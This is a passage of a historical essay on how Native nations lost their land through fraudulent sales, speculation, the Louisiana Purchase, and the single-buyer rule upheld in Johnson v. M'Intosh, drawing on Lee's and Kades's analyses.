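In other sales the seller lost because the buyer cheated, and a better forecast would not have helped. The best-known example is the Walking Purchase of 1737 in Pennsylvania. Thomas Penn, a son of the colony's founder, was short of money and had already begun selling land that the Delaware (the English name for the Lenape) had not given up. His officials produced what they said was a copy of a 1686 deed in which the Delaware had sold the land that stretched as far as a man could walk in a day and a half.

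The Delaware agreed to let the Penns measure the land by a walk, and they seem to have expected an ordinary one, with stops to eat and smoke. The Penns hired three fast men, had a path cleared for them and sent horses to carry supplies. One of the men covered about 60 miles. The surveyors then had to draw a line from where he stopped to the Delaware River, and they slanted it to take in far more land than the shortest line would have. The Penns got well over a thousand square miles.

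To tell fraud from unequal foresight, we can ask whether the seller would still have a complaint if both sides had predicted the future equally well. The Delaware clearly would. A Delaware leader who knew what Pennsylvania farms would sell for in 1800 would have lost the same land, because the Penns did not measure what the two sides had agreed to measure. Buyers who got signatures by handing out free liquor, which Central Michigan University thinks was common, didn't need a good forecast either.

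Fraud should be easier to remedy than bad foresight, because a court can compare what a buyer promised with what he did. Yet in 2006 a US appeals court rejected the Delaware Nation's claim to 315 acres of the tract, holding that the sale had ended their title even if Penn had obtained the land by fraud.

### The speculators

The land speculators of the late 1700s are a better test of foresight, because their business depended on prediction. They bought millions of acres that they never meant to farm, hoping to resell them as settlers arrived. They had maps, credit and powerful friends. According to Foner's review of *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, George Washington told his agents to buy as much western Indian land as they could and to keep the matter "a profound secret", because the Proclamation of 1763 had made such purchases illegal.

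In 1788 Oliver Phelps and Nathaniel Gorham agreed to pay Massachusetts about $1 million for the preemption right to some six million acres in western New York, meaning the exclusive right to buy the land from its Native owners. The real price was lower because they could pay in the state's own debt certificates, which traded at about a fifth of their face value. That summer the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, sold Phelps about 2.6 million acres of this land for $5,000 plus $500 a year forever. Even with the annual payments valued at a lump sum of $8,300, the price was about half a cent an acre. Leaders of the Seneca, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, later complained that the agreed price had been twice as high.

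Settlers came to western New York, as Phelps and Gorham had expected. But in 1790 the federal government took over the states' debts, and the certificates that the partners had promised to deliver rose to several times their old price. The partners had not foreseen this rise and could not afford the certificates, so they gave up their claim to the remaining land. Phelps died in 1809, deep in debt.

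Robert Morris, who had organised the finances of the American Revolution, took over much of what the partners lost. He bought more than a million acres from them and soon resold the land in London at a large profit. In 1791 he paid Massachusetts about $333,000 for the preemption right the partners had given up, which covered roughly four million acres. He then sold most of it to a group of Dutch bankers and promised to buy out the Seneca, who still lived there. At Big Tree in September 1797, the Seneca sold all but about 200,000 acres for $100,000, about three cents an acre. The agreement put the money into bank stock held in the US president's name. Unlike the sellers of Manhattan, the Seneca therefore had their proceeds invested, but they drew the income each year, so the investment did not compound.

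Five months later Morris was in a debtors' prison. He had borrowed to buy millions of acres elsewhere and lots in the new city of Washington, and could not sell them fast enough to pay his lenders. He owed nearly $3 million and stayed in prison for more than three years.

The Dutch bankers did better. Their Holland Land Company owned about 3.3 million acres in western New York, surveyed them carefully and sold them as small farms, mostly on credit, over nearly four decades. It made a modest return there and did worse on its land in Pennsylvania. Unlike many other frontier speculators, its investors never went bankrupt.

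The Scioto Company owned almost nothing. In 1787 its promoters obtained an option from Congress to buy more than three million acres in Ohio, at roughly two-thirds of a dollar an acre in depreciated government paper. One of them, William Duer, was secretary of the federal board that handled the deal. The company's agents in Paris sold farms on this land to hundreds of French people before the company had paid for any of it. When the buyers arrived in 1790, they found that their deeds were worthless. Duer went bankrupt in 1792 after speculating in government debt, and spent most of the rest of his life imprisoned for debt.

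### Yazoo and *Fletcher v. Peck*

The largest of these deals depended on bribery. In January 1795 the Georgia legislature sold about 35 million acres, most of what is now Alabama and Mississippi, to four companies for $500,000, or less than a cent and a half an acre. The companies had promised a share to nearly every legislator who voted for the sale. Angry voters threw those legislators out, and in 1796 a new legislature cancelled the sale and burned the records. By then the companies had resold much of the land. A group of New England investors bought 11 million acres at about ten cents an acre on the day of the cancellation.

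The resulting quarrel reached the Supreme Court as *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers who had paid in good faith, because a state's grant was a contract and the Constitution protected contracts. Most of the Yazoo country still belonged to the Creek, Cherokee, Choctaw and Chickasaw, who had taken no part in the sale or the lawsuit. Marshall addressed their rights in a few lines at the end of his opinion, writing that courts must respect Indian title until it was lawfully extinguished, but that the state could still own the land subject to that title and sell it.

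In *Fletcher v. Peck*, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could sell land while a Native nation was still living on it. Speculators could then trade the land among themselves for years without asking the residents. Justice William Johnson objected that Georgia had only a possibility of acquiring the land and could not have sold more than that. According to Oberly's review of *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, constitutional scholars know the case for its ruling on contracts and tend to overlook the part about Native land. The Court repeated and expanded that part thirteen years later in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*.

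In 1814 Congress set aside up to $5 million for people with Yazoo claims, ten times what Georgia had charged for the land. Investors who kept their claims and had friends in Congress could get money for land they had never possessed.

### How buyers gained while speculators failed

Most of these men were right that settlers would come and land prices would rise. They failed because their debts came due before prices had risen enough. Suppose a speculator borrows $100,000 at 6 percent to buy forest that brings in no income, and correctly predicts that it will be worth $400,000 in twenty years. If his lenders wait until then, he will owe about $321,000 and make a profit of about $79,000. But if they demand repayment in the fifth year, during a financial panic, he will owe about $134,000, and the forest might sell for only $60,000. He then goes to prison because he can't repay the rest.

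Financial reserves and political access separate the winners from the losers much better than skill at prediction does. The Dutch bankers were using largely their own money, so they could wait, and they could lose on Pennsylvania and carry on. Morris had staked everything on prices rising soon. He made a quick fortune on his first New York purchase because he sold before the market turned, and a few years later the same habits ruined him. Political access helped the Yazoo claimants get paid. It also gave Duer an option on Ohio, but it could not save him once his credit was gone.

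Which buyers went bankrupt made little difference to the Native sellers. When Phelps and Gorham ran out of money, the land that the Haudenosaunee had sold them passed to Morris, then to his buyers in London, and eventually to farmers. None of it went back to the Haudenosaunee. Much of what a ruined speculator lost went to other colonists and Europeans, such as those who had sold him land when prices were highest. The largest gain came from the first sale, when a Native nation sold land for a few cents an acre or less, and the buyers as a group kept that gain however badly they later traded with one another.

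Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that colonial and American customs and laws kept down the cost of taking Native land, partly by preventing buyers from bidding against each other. Settlers lowered the cost further as they spread, because they brought disease and thinned the game, which made the land less useful to the people still living on it. Land speculators were often poor forecasters, but buyers as a class could still gain because the first price was so low and settlers kept arriving.

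## The Louisiana Purchase: selling rights over land that others hold

When Georgia sold the Yazoo lands in 1795, Native nations were still living on them. France made the same kind of sale, on a much larger scale, in a treaty signed in Paris on 30 April 1803. The United States agreed to pay $15 million for Louisiana, a territory that ran from the Mississippi River towards the Rocky Mountains. Textbooks still call this one of history's great bargains, at about three cents an acre.

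France did not own most of the land in the Louisiana Purchase. Lee (2017) estimates in *Accounting for Conquest* that in 1804 the United States gained practical authority over about 18,000 square miles of Louisiana, which covered at least 811,000. In that small settled area, France sold the right to tax and govern, as Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* explains. Elsewhere it sold an imperial claim, chiefly preemption, which is the exclusive right to buy the land from its Native owners. Acquiring that land took the United States more than 150 years and cost far more than the $15 million it paid France. The well-known figure of three cents an acre divides only the payment to France by the area of the whole territory, so it leaves out the later cost of acquiring the land.

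### Why France sold

France had regained Louisiana from Spain in a treaty of 1800. Napoleon wanted it mainly to supply wood and food to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Before the French Revolution, Saint-Domingue had exported more sugar and coffee than anywhere else in the world. Toussaint Louverture, a Black general, had since taken control there, and in the winter of 1801–02 Napoleon sent about 40,000 soldiers and sailors to depose him.

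The expedition forced Louverture to accept a ceasefire, but then yellow fever struck the army, and Black workers who feared a return to slavery rebelled. The French commander died of the fever in November 1802. Napoleon had also planned to send a fleet to Louisiana, but ice in the Dutch ports delayed it, and then Saint-Domingue needed the reinforcements. By early 1803 he could see that the expedition would fail, according to BnF's *The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase*, and without Saint-Domingue he had little use for Louisiana. War with Britain was about to resume. His advisers warned that the British navy would probably seize New Orleans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

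François Barbé-Marbois, the treasury minister who handled the sale, later recorded how Napoleon explained it to him on 10 April 1803. Townsend's *Napoleon renounces Louisiana* reproduces the passage. Napoleon said he knew what he was giving up, and that if he charged what Louisiana was worth to the United States, the price "would have no limits". But he had to sell, so he would be moderate, and he told Barbé-Marbois to keep that to himself. He wanted 50 million francs and would not take less.

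If this account is accurate, France foresaw the land's value fairly well but had a poor alternative to selling. Napoleon was willing to accept as little as 50 million francs, though he believed the buyer would pay far more. One reason to doubt the account is that Barbé-Marbois published it more than twenty years later, when everyone could see how fast the American West was growing. As a minister who had sold half of it, he had good reason to show that the French government had known what it was giving up.

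Still, the military position alone could justify the sale. Suppose Napoleon thought Britain had a nine in ten chance of taking Louisiana and keeping it. Turning down 60 million francs would then make sense only if the colony was worth more than 600 million to France. A perfect forecast of what the land would be worth to American farmers in 1850 wouldn't have changed this, because France expected to have lost the land by then.

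One opponent of the sale in Napoleon's circle, whose memoir USGenNet reproduces in part, thought the French legislature would have rejected it by a large majority if Napoleon had asked. He argued that even if France lost a war and had to make sacrifices for peace, it could hardly do worse than give up one of its finest colonies for so little. He was right that France might have kept Louisiana after a war. But France would have received nothing for the colony if it had surrendered it at a peace conference, and Napoleon wanted money to fight with.

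### What the Americans had meant to buy

The American government wanted much less land than it got. Secretary of State James Madison gave the two envoys their instructions on 2 March 1803, in *Letter from James Madison to Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*. They were to buy East and West Florida and New Orleans, the port through which western farmers shipped their crops. Under this plan, France would keep everything west of the Mississippi. The United States would offer 30 million livres (a livre was worth about one franc), and President Jefferson was willing to pay up to 50 million.

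Madison understood the seller's position. He listed the shaky peace in Europe, France's poor finances and the expense of holding the West Indies. He also arranged an advance payment so that the envoys could take advantage of the French government's urgent need for money. According to the Library of Congress, Jefferson had already concluded in 1802 that Britain would try to capture Louisiana if France claimed it.

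In April the French foreign minister, Talleyrand, surprised Livingston by asking what the United States would pay for the whole territory. Livingston suggested 20 million francs. *An American Expansion* sets out the haggling that followed. Barbé-Marbois asked for 100 million and wanted the United States to take over the claims of American citizens whose property French ships had seized. When Livingston declined, Barbé-Marbois came down to 60 million plus the claims. The Americans offered 40 million and then 50 million, but he held out for 60 million and got it.

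The text in the National Archives' *The Louisiana Purchase* shows that the final price had two parts. France received the 60 million francs as $11.25 million in US government bonds paying 6 percent interest. The United States also agreed to pay its own citizens up to 20 million francs, or $3.75 million, that France owed them. Madison's limit of 50 million francs had included such claims, so the envoys overspent by as much as 60 percent. They also bought different territory than they were sent to buy, since the treaty did not mention the Floridas. Madison approved the deal in his July letter *To Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*, but acknowledged that the envoys had had no authority to buy the western part.

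The American buyers owed little of their good fortune to foresight. They had sent envoys to buy the port of New Orleans, and France, which was in trouble, offered them the whole Louisiana territory.

France could not wait for its money, because the United States did not have to start repaying the bonds for fifteen years. Two banking houses, Barings of London and Hope of Amsterdam, solved the problem through a private contract that the treaty documents do not mention. *Setting Up the Finance for the Louisiana Purchase* (Neal, 2024) reports that Alexander Baring took over France's rights to the bonds and agreed to pay 52 million francs in 92 weekly instalments, with the remaining 8 million as commission. One of his partners had proposed bribing influential people in both countries to keep the business in the bankers' hands. France received only 2 million francs more than the minimum Napoleon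 had named. The deal also meant that a London bank helped fund a government at war with Britain.

### What Native nations received

For about seventy years, scholars relied on a guess that the United States had paid Native nations $300 million for the same territory. The guess came from Felix Cohen, a government lawyer who was campaigning in the 1940s for a commission to hear Native nations' claims. He wanted to convince Congress that the country had generally paid for its land and that the remaining debts would therefore be small. In 1945 he told a House committee that he had not tried to work out the total.

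Lee worked it out from records the government had compiled to defend itself against Native nations, which had been suing over broken or unfair treaties since 1881. To reduce any award, the government's lawyers wanted to subtract what it had already spent on the nation that was suing, so auditors went through the old receipts. For one Sioux case, they spent seven years on 600,000 vouchers. In another case, they listed $200 for 40 barrels of salt. These accounts are much better evidence of what the government spent than of what the sellers received, since a treaty payment could be a blacksmith's salary.

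The 1803 treaty did not give Louisiana clear boundaries, so Lee used the smallest plausible area, about 519 million acres. He identified 222 cessions within it between 1804 and 1970, made by treaties, later agreements, statutes and orders. Where a cession crossed the boundary, he counted only part of the payment. For each cession he preferred the figure that a court or claims commission had accepted. If there was no ruling, he used the auditors' reports, and then treaties and other official records.

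These choices mostly lowered his total. For a Sac and Fox cession of 1804, for example, Lee used the $20,000 in payments that the Indian Claims Commission counted, not the roughly $131,000 that the auditors had found. He also left out spending on the army and civil administration, which helped the government get the land but did not go to the people who gave it up.

The 222 cessions covered 576 million acres, more than the whole territory, because the government often moved one nation onto land it had bought from another and then bought the land again. In part of western Oklahoma, for example, it obtained cessions from the Osage, the Creek, the Comanche and Kiowa, and finally the Cheyenne and Arapaho. The United States took about 5 percent of Louisiana without any cession. Native nations had given up more than half of the total by the start of the Civil War in 1861, and nearly 98 percent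 by 1900.

Lee found that the United States spent about $2.6 billion on these cessions from 1804 to 2012. In 1803 dollars, this is about $418 million, or about 73 cents per acre ceded, compared with 2.9 cents per acre for the French claim. In total, Native nations received about 28 times as much as France.

The 73-cent figure is a poor guide to what sellers got at the time because it includes money that Native nations won later, often from a court and often more than a century after the cession. The study's dataset, *Federal Disbursements for Indian Title in the Louisiana Territory, 1804-2012* (2017), separates this money from the original payments.

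| Type of payment | Amount in dollars of the time |
|---|---|
| Original payments for 222 cessions | $188 million |
| Court of Claims awards, 20 cases | $17 million |
| Indian Claims Commission awards, 106 cases | $372 million |
| Trust-fund cases and settlements | $262 million |
| 14 other settlements, 1992–2011 | almost $1.8 billion |

The original payments make up about 7 percent of the money, or 46 percent after adjustment for inflation. The 14 recent settlements account for about two-thirds of the unadjusted total but concern less than 1 percent of the land. They are so large because they included interest or the value of natural resources, which most earlier awards left out.

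The original payments averaged 31.3 cents an acre, but the median was only 3.4 cents, the rate the Blackfeet received for nearly 12 million acres in 1855. Native nations typically got little more for an acre of land than France had got for a claim to an acre it did not control.

Spending totals that include later awards can hide how little a nation was paid at the time, as the Sac and Fox case shows. In 1804 a Sac and Fox delegation went to St. Louis to prevent American retaliation for the killing of three squatters, and signed away 3.6 million acres. In 1973 the Indian Claims Commission found that they had received half a cent an acre. It valued the part west of the Mississippi at 60 cents an acre and ordered the government to pay the 59.5-cent difference. Slate points out that the award carried no interest, so in 1973 the government paid only the sum it had owed in 1804. In an account of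 total spending, the Sac and Fox appear to have received the full price of that land. But nobody who signed in 1804 received the award, and the nation had gone 169 years without the use of the land or the money.

### The Quapaw cession of 1818

The Quapaw lived along the lower Arkansas River. In August 1818 their leaders signed a treaty in St. Louis with William Clark, governor of Missouri Territory, and the fur trader Auguste Chouteau. According to the treaty text published by Oklahoma State University, they gave up a huge area, mostly south of the Arkansas River, and kept a smaller tract. In return they received goods worth $4,000 and a promise of $1,000 worth more each year.

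The Arkansas State Archives' *As the Arkansas Territory Grew, Quapaw Nation Shrank* (2020) puts the area at around 30 million acres, while Littleton's judgment in *Quapaw Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1954) gives 43.5 million. If we value the permanent annuity at $20,000, as the claims commission did for an identical annuity in the Sac and Fox case, the whole price was $24,000, or one cent for every 12 to 18 acres.

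This price looks less absurd if the Quapaw had only a weak claim to most of the land. They numbered about 500 in 1818, down from 5,000 or 6,000 in 1541. The Indian Claims Commission decided that they had not shown exclusive possession of any definite part of what they ceded. Littleton agreed in the Court of Claims, so the Quapaw got no further payment for it. On this reasoning, a nation that lost nine-tenths of its people to epidemics and other disasters could also lose its right to be paid for the land those people had used. Yet the government had bought the same claim in 1818 because it needed a clear title.

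Clark had instructions to obtain land that the government could trade to nations living east of the Mississippi, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Indian Removal*. The Choctaw were unimpressed with the government's offer until Andrew Jackson warned them that refusing would displease the president, according to the same entry. In October 1820 they agreed to exchange part of their land in Mississippi for some of the former Quapaw land. In the preamble to Choctaw Nation's *1820 Treaty of Doak's Stand* (2022), the negotiators described the exchange as a small part of the Choctaw homeland in return for "a country beyond the Mississippi River".

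In 1840 the federal official T. Hartley Crawford sent the secretary of war a table of Indian land purchases. It valued land that the government gave in exchange for Indian land at $1.25 an acre, then the minimum price of public land. At that rate, land that had cost the government less than a tenth of a cent an acre counted as a payment of more than 1,200 times that amount. This ratio overstates the government's profit, since the government also had to survey its land and could not have sold tens of millions of acres at once. But it shows how much more land was worth to a seller who could give a title that American buyers would accept.

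The tract that the Quapaw kept allows a fairer comparison, because their right to it was not in doubt. They sold it in 1824, after settlers and officials in Arkansas pressed for it. According to the Arkansas State Archives, the government was late with their annuity that summer, and about 100 Quapaw who were short of money went to Little Rock to demand it. The acting governor paid them and opened negotiations for the rest of their land. They refused at first but signed in November. The government paid $28,037 for 1.16 million acres, or 2.4 cents an acre. The claims commission later found that the land was worth 85 cents an acre at the time, about 35 times as much.

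Poor foresight explains only part of this. The 1818 treaty stated that the Quapaw could hunt on the ceded land only until the United States assigned it to other Native nations, so they had some warning of what the buyer intended. They may not have expected to lose the tract they kept less than six years later. But the treaty also barred them from selling that tract without the government's approval, and by 1824 many of them were in hardship. Their chief, Heckaton, seems to have understood the danger, since he asked after signing, "If we leave it, where shall we go?"

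### Bargaining over someone who is absent

Napoleon and the Quapaw both sold from a weak position, but Napoleon sold a claim to land where other people lived. Two well-informed parties can reach a deal that suits them both at the expense of a third party who has no say in it. The price they agree on does not measure what the third party stands to lose.

Suppose a nation values its land at 100, and two empires would each pay up to 10,000 for it. If they bid against each other, the price will approach 10,000. But one empire could pay the other 3,000 to withdraw and then offer the nation 150. The empire that withdraws gains 3,000 and the one that buys gains 6,850. Their combined gain of 9,850 is what the nation loses compared with competitive bidding, even though neither empire has deceived or threatened it.

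The real case was less simple, since no European power was going to bid such sums for the Great Plains. Rival empires mattered more to Native nations as trading partners and allies than as buyers of land. The treaty of 1803 at first changed very little for nations far beyond American settlements. If France had kept its claim, they might have faced British or French colonists instead. The harm to them grew as the United States became strong enough to enforce its exclusive right.

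The negotiators did consider people who took no part in the negotiations. Madison wrote that fully respecting the inhabitants' rights might require their consent, though he had no doubt they would give it. He was thinking of people who would become American citizens, which in practice meant the colonists. The treaty promised the inhabitants citizenship, and protection for their property and religion in the meantime, but nobody asked for their consent. The United States also promised to honour Spain's treaties with Native nations until it and those nations agreed on new terms. Because Native nations had not signed the treaty, this promise was formally made to France, which had little reason to enforce it after giving up the territory.

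The treaty of 1824 required the Quapaw to move to the country of the Caddo, on the Red River, and become part of that nation, but the Caddo were not parties to the treaty. They gave the Quapaw some land but refused to take them into their nation. Repeated floods on that land destroyed the Quapaw's crops. Many of the Quapaw died, and survivors who went back to the Arkansas River found settlers taking the small farms they tried to start there.

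## When only one buyer is allowed

When the Quapaw sold their last tract in Arkansas in 1824, the law allowed them only one buyer, the federal government. British and American officials had long defended this rule as a protection against swindlers. It did keep some swindlers out, but it also prevented anyone from outbidding the government.

### From the Proclamation to the Intercourse Acts

Massachusetts restricted private purchases of Native land as early as 1634. Later versions of its law punished even an attempted purchase with a fine of twice the land's value or six months in prison. Nearly every colony passed a similar law, but private buyers kept trying to buy Native land.

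In 1763 the British government ruled that Indians in all its colonies could sell land in the areas open to settlement only to the Crown, at a public meeting. *The Royal Proclamation of 7 October 1763* justifies the rule on the grounds that buyers had committed "great Frauds and Abuses", which had hurt the Crown's interests and angered the Indians. West of the Appalachians, the king forbade purchases and settlement without special permission, and ordered squatters to leave.

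The public meeting made some frauds harder. A trader could no longer get a few men drunk in private and obtain a deed that a colonial court would accept. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *250th Anniversary of the Royal Proclamation of 1763* still describes the procedure as a way to prevent abuse. But the king applied the single-buyer rule only to land. Any subject with a free licence could trade with Native nations in other goods. Proprietors could also keep buying land in the colonies they owned, so the rule would not have excluded the Penns, who had carried out the Walking Purchase.

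The United States kept the system. *An Act to regulate trade and intercourse with the Indian tribes*, passed by Congress in 1790, required a federal treaty for any sale of tribal land, whether the buyer was a state or a private party. Holders of a preemption right, such as Robert Morris in western New York, could still buy, but only at such a treaty. The act was temporary, and Congress replaced it with stricter ones. The *Indian Trade and Intercourse Act of 1793* repeated the treaty requirement and added criminal penalties, even for privately negotiating to buy land.

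### The Illinois and Wabash purchases

The lawsuit that confirmed the rule arose from two attempts to get around it. In June 1773 William Murray, an agent for a group of Philadelphia merchants, arrived at the British fort at Kaskaskia, on the Mississippi. Local officials warned him that private purchases were forbidden. On 5 July he bought two large tracts from the Kaskaskia, Peoria and Cahokia for himself and 21 partners, who called themselves the Illinois Company. Few of the sellers' people were left. They had numbered about 10,500 in 1680 and would number about 500 by 1800, and they could no longer keep their neighbours off the land.

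A sister venture, the Wabash Company, bought two more tracts from the Piankashaw in October 1775. Its members included Lord Dunmore, the governor of Virginia, who had recommended the Illinois Company's claim to London. Kades found evidence that the Piankashaw who signed did not have the support of their nation.

The buyers knew the rule but hoped for an exception. British officials had written a legal opinion about private purchases from rulers in India, and the buyers had an altered version that left out the mention of India. They also lobbied for more than thirty years. James Wilson, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote at least five petitions to Congress on their behalf. The companies offered the United States as much as three-quarters of the land if it would recognise their title to the rest, and pointed out that the government would then not have to pay the Indians for the land again.

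Congress refused to recognise the purchases. A congressional committee explained in 1811 that doing so would undermine "the great system of policy" for dealing with Native nations. Kades thinks the refusal saved money in the long run, even though it meant paying twice for these tracts, because recognising the purchases would have encouraged every speculator to bid for the next ones.

Meanwhile, the government itself bought the land. In 1803 William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, obtained 8.9 million acres, including both of the Illinois Company's tracts. The main sellers were the Kaskaskia, of whom the United States had counted 30 men, women and children in 1796.

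### *Johnson v. M'Intosh*

Thomas Johnson, an investor in the Wabash Company, died in 1819 and left his claim to his son and grandson. They sued William McIntosh, who had bought nearly 12,000 acres in Illinois from the federal government in 1815 and received the deeds three years later. Kades mapped the two sides' claims and found that they did not overlap. McIntosh disputed none of the alleged facts, and after winning in the lower court he made it easy for his opponents to appeal. Kades concludes that the two sides probably staged the dispute to get a ruling.

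The Supreme Court heard the case in February 1823 and decided it nine days after the arguments ended. Chief Justice Marshall laid down a rule for the whole country, though he could have ruled only that the Proclamation of 1763 made these particular purchases illegal. He wrote that the European power that discovered a territory gained the sole right, as against other European powers, to acquire land from the people who lived there. Each power decided how its own subjects could deal with those people, and the British colonies had consistently refused to recognise private purchases.

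A colonist who bought from a Native nation therefore got only what that nation could give him under its own laws. Marshall wrote that such a buyer "incorporates himself with them". If the nation later sold the same land to the United States, American courts could not help the first buyer. The companies lost because the government had since bought the land.

Marshall also held that the government could end Indian title only "by purchase or by conquest". Later rulings limited conquest to defensive or otherwise just wars, so in principle a peaceful nation could refuse every offer. Marshall did not discuss how the rule would affect prices. Justice Joseph Story, who had joined the unanimous opinion, argued in a speech five years later that the rule violated "natural law and moral right".

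Kades calls the Illinois and Piankashaw the real winners because they sold the same land twice and kept both payments. His own account shows this is only partly true. In 1809 the government acquired one of the Wabash tracts from five other nations and paid the Piankashaw nothing for it.

### What a second bidder is worth

Suppose a forest is worth 100 to the nation that hunts in it, and three buyers would pay up to 700, 900 and 1,000 for it. If all three may bid, the price climbs until the second buyer drops out at 900, and the third gets the forest for slightly more. The nation gains about 800 and the buyer about 100.

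Now suppose only the third buyer may bid. He offers 101, and the nation can only accept or keep the forest. If it believes he will never offer more, accepting leaves it better off by 1. The buyer gains 899. Nobody has lied, and the nation may know exactly what the forest is worth to the buyer. A better forecast would therefore not get the nation a better price, though it would have for the landowner who had not heard about the railway.

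The nation could refuse 101 and hold out for 900. It is the only seller of this forest and he is the only buyer, and any price between 100 and 1,000 leaves both better off. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly. Kades compares it to a ship that finds another adrift with $1 million in gold aboard. If the rescue costs $10,000, the fee could be almost anything between $10,000 and $1 million. The single-buyer rule removes the rival bid that guaranteed the nation 900, so the price depends on bargaining.

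The United States had several advantages in that bargaining. It could often find someone else to sell the same land. In August 1804 Harrison bought a tract in southern Indiana from the Delaware, and within two weeks the Piankashaw, who also claimed it, signed too because they feared losing their share. American negotiators also had more practice. Harrison negotiated 13 treaties between 1803 and 1815, while a leading chief might negotiate two or three major ones in his life. In 1809 the Miami asked Harrison for the price at which Americans sold land to one another. He replied that he would "extinguish the council fire" unless they accepted the substance of his terms, which Kades reads as a veiled threat of war.

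### Kades's account of efficient expropriation

Kades uses the term "efficient expropriation" for the way colonial and American law kept down the cost of taking land. He counts the colonists' lives, time and money as costs. The process was efficient only for the buyers, since the sellers' losses did not count.

The colonists had to stop bidding against one another, which was difficult because each gained by outbidding the others. Kades imagines two buyers and two tracts, which we can take to be an acre each. Each acre resells for $3. If both buyers hold back, each gets an acre for 2 cents and makes $2.98. If they compete, the price rises to $1 an acre and each makes $2. But if one holds back while the other bids $1, the higher bidder takes both acres and makes $4, and the other makes nothing. Each buyer therefore does better by bidding high, whatever the other does. When both bid high, they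 make $4 together instead of $5.96, and the difference goes to the Native sellers. A law that voids private purchases prevents this competition. It is also cheap to enforce, because few people will pay much for a deed that no court will uphold.

Settlers then made the land less valuable to the people who still held it. They brought smallpox, cleared forest, and let loose pigs and cattle that competed with wild animals for food. They also hunted for skins. Harrison wrote in 1801 that one white hunter destroyed more game than five Indians. Massachusetts had so few deer left by 1718 that it banned hunting them for three years.

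In the example above, suppose the loss of game cuts the forest's value to the nation from 100 to 30. A single buyer can now offer 31. If three buyers were bidding, the price would still be about 900, because the second-highest bidder would pay that much to farm the land. Thinning the game therefore lowers the price mainly when the seller has nobody else to sell to. American law let a farmer sue a neighbour whose smoke ruined his crops, but Native nations had no such remedy when nearby settlements thinned their game.

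American leaders expected this to happen. In 1783 General Philip Schuyler advised Congress to avoid a costly war, since advancing settlement would drive off the game and the Indians would move away and sell. George Washington agreed that they would be "as ready to sell, as we are to buy". Because they foresaw this, they knew the government could save money by waiting. But some sellers had seen the same thing coming much earlier. Miantonomo, the Narragansett leader who had let Roger Williams graze hogs on his islands, warned in 1642 that English livestock were eating the grass and spoiling the clam banks, and that "we shall all be starved", but he could not prevent the outcome.

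The government also made frontier land cheap for settlers. Each new family made the district behind it safer and the land ahead of it cheaper for the government to buy, but few families wanted to go first. From 1800 a settler could buy land at $2 an acre by paying 50 cents at once and the rest within five years. Congress later gave many squatters the first right to buy the land they occupied, and eventually gave land away. An act of 1842 offered 160 acres in Florida to any man able to bear arms who would improve the land for five years. Within two years, settlers had taken permits for 167,680 of the 200,000 acres available. Their arrival thinned the game further, which lowered the price of the next cession.

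### Why this cost less than war or open bidding

War was destructive even for the winner. King Philip's War in the 1670s killed about one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's men and damaged or destroyed more than half its towns. Kades illustrates the choice with a bargaining game in which a peaceful transfer of land is worth 10 in total.

| United States | Native nation | Result for the United States | Result for the nation |
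|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | Tough | 2, after a war | 0, after a war |
| Tough | Conciliatory | 9 | 1 |
| Conciliatory | Tough | 3 | 7 |
| Conciliatory | Conciliatory | 5 | 5 |

War destroys 8 of the 10, so even the worst bargain leaves the United States better off than winning a war. The threat of war still helps it, because a nation that expects the United States to fight will accept 1 rather than get nothing. Open bidding would also have avoided war, but it would have given the sellers much more of the gain. A government that wanted to spend as little as possible did best as the only bidder, with settlers living nearby and an army it could threaten to use.

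### Was fraud the real reason?

Private buyers had in fact cheated Indian sellers, so the Proclamation's complaint about fraud was not just a pretext. South Carolina banned private purchases in 1739 because of such fraud, and New York's constitution of 1777 gave the same reason. Both also mentioned the anger that these frauds caused among the Indians. A cheated nation might go to war, and other colonists would then suffer for one buyer's dishonesty. Even a government that cared only about money would therefore have wanted to prevent fraud, so we cannot infer a government's motive from the ban alone.

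Kades's better evidence is that governments could have fought fraud without ending competition. They could have required buyers to negotiate at a government post and prove that the sale was fair. They could also have auctioned the land on the selling nation's behalf, kept enough to cover their costs and handed over the rest. This is a good argument that protecting sellers did not require a low price, but it is weaker evidence of what officials intended. A government that could not keep squatters out might not have been able to run honest auctions on the frontier.

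Courts could enforce the Proclamation's ban on private purchases by rejecting the deeds, but enforcing its ban on settlement required soldiers. In the 1780s the army destroyed some squatters' homes and fields in the Ohio Valley three times, and the squatters still came back. The Proclamation therefore lowered the prices Native nations could get for their land, but gave them much less protection from settlers than it was supposed to.

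Native nations sometimes accepted having only one buyer, as the chiefs who agreed to the Crown's terms at Niagara in 1764 did. By 1793, a confederacy of nations north of the Ohio River had rejected the restriction. Its leaders told American commissioners that they could sell their land "whenever and to whomever we please". They added that if Britain had granted the United States an exclusive right to buy, that was a matter between those two countries.

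Other scholars judge the law differently. Felix Cohen, the government lawyer who guessed at the cost of Louisiana, thought the sellers had been satisfied with the price except in a few cases of military pressure. He admired Marshall's ruling as a way to protect Native rights against people who wanted to take the land outright. Robert Williams, a law professor writing in 1990, saw the ruling as part of a racist legal tradition that made conquest look lawful. If Williams is right, Kades is too kind to the law when he discusses it in terms of costs. Kades replies that neither view explains why Marshall let Native nations keep their land but not sell it freely.

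Kades's theory may explain too much, because it can fit either outcome. If the government fights, war must have been worth the cost, and if it pays, paying must have been cheaper. The wars that squatters provoked fit less well. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that settlements by a few intruders could cost other Americans, in taxes, a thousand times what the settlements were worth. Kades accounts for these wars by treating lawless settlers as a cost the government could not fully control. He also accepts that judges can adopt a rule that saves money without realising that it does. These concessions leave his case stronger as an account of what the laws did than as evidence that anyone planned those effects.

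### What the sellers received

By Kades's estimate, Native nations typically received about 2 cents an acre or less, while the government charged settlers at least $2. As with the former Quapaw land, the gap exaggerates the government's profit. But even if the government waited forty years for its $2, at 6 percent interest that sum was worth about 19 cents on the day of the treaty, nearly ten times what the sellers got.

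The Indian Claims Commission's valuations are a fairer comparison, because they estimate what land was worth when a Native nation gave it up. Another measure is the price of the exclusive right to buy land in New York, which Massachusetts sold separately from the land.

| Sellers | Price per acre | Comparison |
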